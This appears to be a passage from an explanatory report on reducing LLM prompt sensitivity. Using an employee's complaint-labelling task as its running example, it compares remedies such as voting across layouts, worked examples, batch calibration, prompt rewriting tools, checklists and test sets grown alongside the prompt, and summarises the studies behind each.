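In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested voting across prompts with two large models on ten classification and multiple-choice tasks. The prompts differed only in layout, such as capital letters, punctuation and the numbering of options.

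| Model | Accuracy, one layout | Accuracy, vote | Spread, one layout | Spread, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 62.5% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 74.2% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |

Voting made the results steadier but hardly more accurate. If GPT-4.1's errors had been independent, a vote of five would have raised its accuracy to roughly 72%, so the layouts must have shared most of their errors. The gain of 0.1 points is far below the 1.5 points the employee needs to cover the cost of five reasoned answers. Voting is more useful for protecting against a bad layout. On a few tasks, the gap between the best and worst single layouts reached 8 to 10 points, and voting narrowed the gap in 19 of the 20 combinations of task and model. Voting across paraphrases might help more, if they share fewer errors than layouts do.

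The employee could also accept the labels on which all five versions agree and read the complaints on which they split three to two herself. She would still miss the errors that all five share. She can't use a vote to write a letter to a customer, because five drafts will rarely be identical.

### Cheaper methods at run time

Adding a worked example to the prompt may help more than adding four calls. Chatterjee and colleagues found, as Qin and colleagues did, that most of the benefit came from the first example. The example makes every prompt longer, so it adds to the cost of each call. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that Qwen3 8B scored an average of 0.66 with four examples in the prompt, compared with 0.63 after fine-tuning on a single template and 0.67 after the best multi-template fine-tuning. On the other three models, which were much weaker before training, fine-tuning worked much better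 than examples.

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several other methods against a prompt containing two worked examples. They used eight open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters, 52 tasks and ten prompt layouts per task.

| Method | How it works | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Corrects the model's general leaning towards certain labels | 6 of 8 | Almost none |
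| Template ensemble | Averages each label's probability over five layouts | 4 of 8 | Four extra runs per item |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Trains the model on varied layouts | 1 of 8 | Training, once |

Batch calibration averages each label's log-probability over a batch of items and subtracts that average from the label's log-probability for each item. Suppose one layout makes the model lean towards "High", with an average log-probability of −0.5 for "High" and −1.5 for "Medium". A complaint with −0.7 for "High" and −1.2 for "Medium" would normally get "High". After the subtraction the values are −0.2 and +0.3, so the label becomes "Medium".

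The correction assumes that the labels are about equally common. If most of the shop's complaints really are urgent, the correction will put some of them in the wrong category. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label account for 90% of the items, calibration's performance dropped more than any other method's and was worse than that of the plain prompt with two examples.

The template ensemble slightly lowered accuracy because one bad layout can outweigh the others in an average. Suppose four layouts give "High" a probability of 0.55 and "Medium" 0.45, while a fifth gives "High" 0.01 and "Medium" 0.99. Averaging the probabilities selects "Medium" by 0.56 to 0.44, but a majority vote selects "High" by four to one.

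Seleznyov and colleagues found that LoRA fine-tuning raised accuracy a good deal but reduced the spread in accuracy on only one model and increased it on another. This fits LoRA's weak results in Sadrieh's tests, though Seleznyov and colleagues varied only the layout.

A developer can also limit the model to the permitted labels. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across layouts was 16 points when the model wrote its own answers and the software accepted only exact matches, and 1.5 points when the software picked the most probable permitted label. Hua and colleagues found that written answers varied less for the same model, but their judge accepted correct answers in any form.

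Calibration, ensembles and this kind of label selection all need the model's probabilities, but an employee with only a chat window can still use worked examples and votes. Prompt search can also aim for robustness. *Beyond Magic Words* (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a search for prompts that still work after paraphrasing.

### Filling gaps in the request

Some tools fill in information missing from the user's prompt. Nam and colleagues built one, AutoPrompter, for a code-editing feature at Google. It infers the missing details from the surrounding code and adds them to the prompt before the model makes the edit. For example, it turned "simplify this" into a request to replace a loop with a list comprehension, a compact way of building a list in Python. The resulting edit shortened the code without changing what it did.

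AutoPrompter improved about 27% of the unsatisfactory edits in the test set without the developer typing anything more. The researchers had fixed about 60% when they could see the desired code, so the surrounding code seems to supply a good part of what prompts leave out. The 27% covers only edits that had gone wrong, so it doesn't measure the tool's effect on prompts that already worked. Each rewrite also requires an extra model call.

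Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (*Conversational User-AI Intervention*, 2025) tried a similar approach on real chatbot conversations in which the user had been dissatisfied. A model rewrote the prompt that had led to the bad reply, using the earlier conversation as a guide. When GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and answered them, a judge preferred the new replies to the originals in 73% to 87% of cases, depending on the type of task. The judge was also GPT-4o, though human ratings were consistent with its judgments.

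Better prompts were only part of the reason. The new replies were compared with those in the original logs, so a stronger answering model could win even without a better prompt. The new replies won 36% of the time when Llama 3 8B both rewrote and answered the prompts, and 59% of the time when GPT-4o answered Llama's rewrites.

A rewriting model often has to guess what the user wants. The dishwasher complaint doesn't include the shop's policy of sending a repairer before giving a refund. A rewriter that assumed the refund comes first would produce a clear, detailed prompt for the wrong letter. The employee should therefore review the rewritten prompt before the model answers it, which takes her some time, or the tool should have access to the shop's policy.

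A form reduces guessing because the user supplies the facts. In *Less Back-and-Forth*, Ghosh (2026) compared short, vague prompts with versions that followed a checklist covering a role or rules for the model, the purpose and audience, and the format of the answer. In a third condition, the model asked one to three questions before answering the vague prompt. Ghosh tested ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on summarising, planning, explaining and coding tasks.

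| Prompt | Average score out of 8 | Exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 5.67 | 1.00 | 962 |
| Checklist | 7.50 | 1.00 | 683 |
| Clarifying questions | 6.67 | 1.96 | 937 |

The checklist prompts were longer, but they led to shorter answers and so used fewer tokens overall. The vague prompts averaged one exchange only because nobody followed up on weak answers. Ghosh did not measure how long the prompts took to write, so it is unknown how much effort the checklist takes.

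The study covers only four tasks, and the people who ran each model also scored its answers. Some of the starting prompts, such as "Generate code for user input", were so vague that almost any added detail would help. The checklist raised the average coding score from 4.67 to 7.83.

Clarifying questions worked slightly better than the checklist on Claude (7.38 against 7.25) but barely helped Grok, which scored 5.50 with them and 5.38 without. Grok often asked relevant questions and then strayed from the task. Questions are better when the user doesn't know what to include, as when the employee forgets the rule about repairers. For letters she writes every day, a form takes less work because she can fill in the shop's rules once and change only the details of each complaint.

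### Reusing prompts and replacing words with controls

People often retype instructions that have worked before. *Promptile* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts reusable pieces, such as "use simple language", from a person's chat history and suggests relevant ones for a new prompt. In a test, 16 students each read two academic papers with a chatbot's help, once using Promptile and once using ordinary ChatGPT with its memory switched on.

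| Average | Promptile | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | 51 | 92 |
| Exchanges | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Input time | 146 seconds | 137 seconds |
| Frustration (7-point scale) | 2.1 | 2.75 |

The students typed less and felt less frustrated, but they didn't write their prompts any faster. The nine-second difference is small compared with the variation between students and could be chance. Wan and colleagues suggest that choosing and deleting suggestions is less annoying than repairing a prompt after a bad answer. Fifteen of the 16 students changed at least one suggestion rather than accepting them all.

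Reuse can also preserve an instruction that only seemed to help. Promptile looks for instructions from prompts that got good replies, so it may keep suggesting one that has no effect.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, replace some of the words in a prompt with controls. Their prototype turns "funny" into a slider, "3 paragraphs" into a counter and "add a table" into a switch. Moving the slider directly changes the probabilities of the next tokens, so the user doesn't have to choose between "quite funny" and "a bit funnier". The prototype also highlights the text each control affected. Twelve people used it and matched a target style more precisely than with written prompts alone.

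The method needs access to the model's probabilities, so a company can't add it to just any chatbot. It also removes only some of the sensitivity to wording, because the rest of the request is still ordinary text and a slider made from "friendly" may work differently from one made from "warm".

### Growing a test set alongside the prompt

People who revise a prompt often struggle to think of enough cases for a regression test. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a system that adds cases as the user revises. It works in a cycle:

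1. The system invents inputs that the current prompt may handle badly and shows the model's answers.
2. The user marks a wrong answer and explains briefly why it is wrong.
3. The system generates similar cases, and the user labels them.
4. The system suggests a revised prompt, which the user can edit.
5. The user compares the old and new answers on all the cases collected so far.

For the employee, the first case might be a leak that a customer has already stopped. If she labels it "Medium" because the damage has ended, the system could then generate cases about a small leak that is still running and a fire that has gone out. Her labels for these would show whether her rule depends on current damage, and the cases would stay in the set as regression tests.

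Lee and Kahng had 16 people write a prompt for moderating online comments, once with this system and once with a plain editor in which they had to invent their own test cases, with up to ten minutes for each task. Participants then labelled 20 new comments, and the researchers checked how well the model's decisions matched those labels.

| Average | Growing test set | Plain editor |
|---|---|---|
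| Test cases | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Saved prompt versions | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Agreement with the participant's labels (F1) | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Participants got better results than with the plain editor, from a similar number of revisions. Their prompts were also longer, at 111 words instead of 81, and nine included concrete examples, compared with two. With the plain editor, four people ended with a prompt that produced exactly the same decisions on the 20 comments as their first one.

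The system also suggested prompt revisions, which the plain editor didn't, so the larger test set may not be the main reason for the improvement. In a simulation with rule-based users, Lee and Kahng removed the explanations and the similar cases but kept the revisions. One cycle then raised accuracy from 40% to 43%, compared with 50% for the full system. The explanations and similar cases therefore seem to matter, at least for users with fixed rules. In a longer simulation, most of the gain came in the first cycle, and accuracy levelled off at about 59% after seven cycles.

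### Matching the remedy to the cause

The employee can use the results of her pilot test to choose a remedy.

| What she sees | Likely cause | What should help | What won't fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter promises a refund | She never gave the rule about repairers | A form, a clarifying question or a tool that can read the policy | Combining paraphrases |
| A clear request gets different labels when the layout changes | The model is sensitive to layout | A vote over several layouts, a worked example or calibration | A clarifying question |
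| The same prompt gets different labels | Run-to-run variation | A vote over repeated runs | A search for synonyms |
| Every wording gets the same wrong label | A shared error | Labelled test cases, then a clearer rule or another model | Any kind of vote |

Combining the answers from several paraphrases can make an underspecified prompt less accurate. Suppose the shop would label the dishwasher complaint "Medium", but the prompt doesn't define urgency, and each paraphrase gives "Medium" 40% of the time and "High" the rest. Even if the paraphrases were independent, a majority vote of five would choose "Medium" only 32% of the time, and the employee would pay five times as much.

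A clarifying question would fix that problem by getting the definition from her, and it would make the label for this complaint less sensitive to wording. But if the model still changed its answer whenever the labels were on separate lines, another question would waste her time, since she would already have said everything a person would need to know.

She should therefore define the labels and add a worked example before she uses voting. If the five versions of her improved template then agree on nearly every complaint, she can keep one and use the time saved to check whether the labels they agree on are correct.
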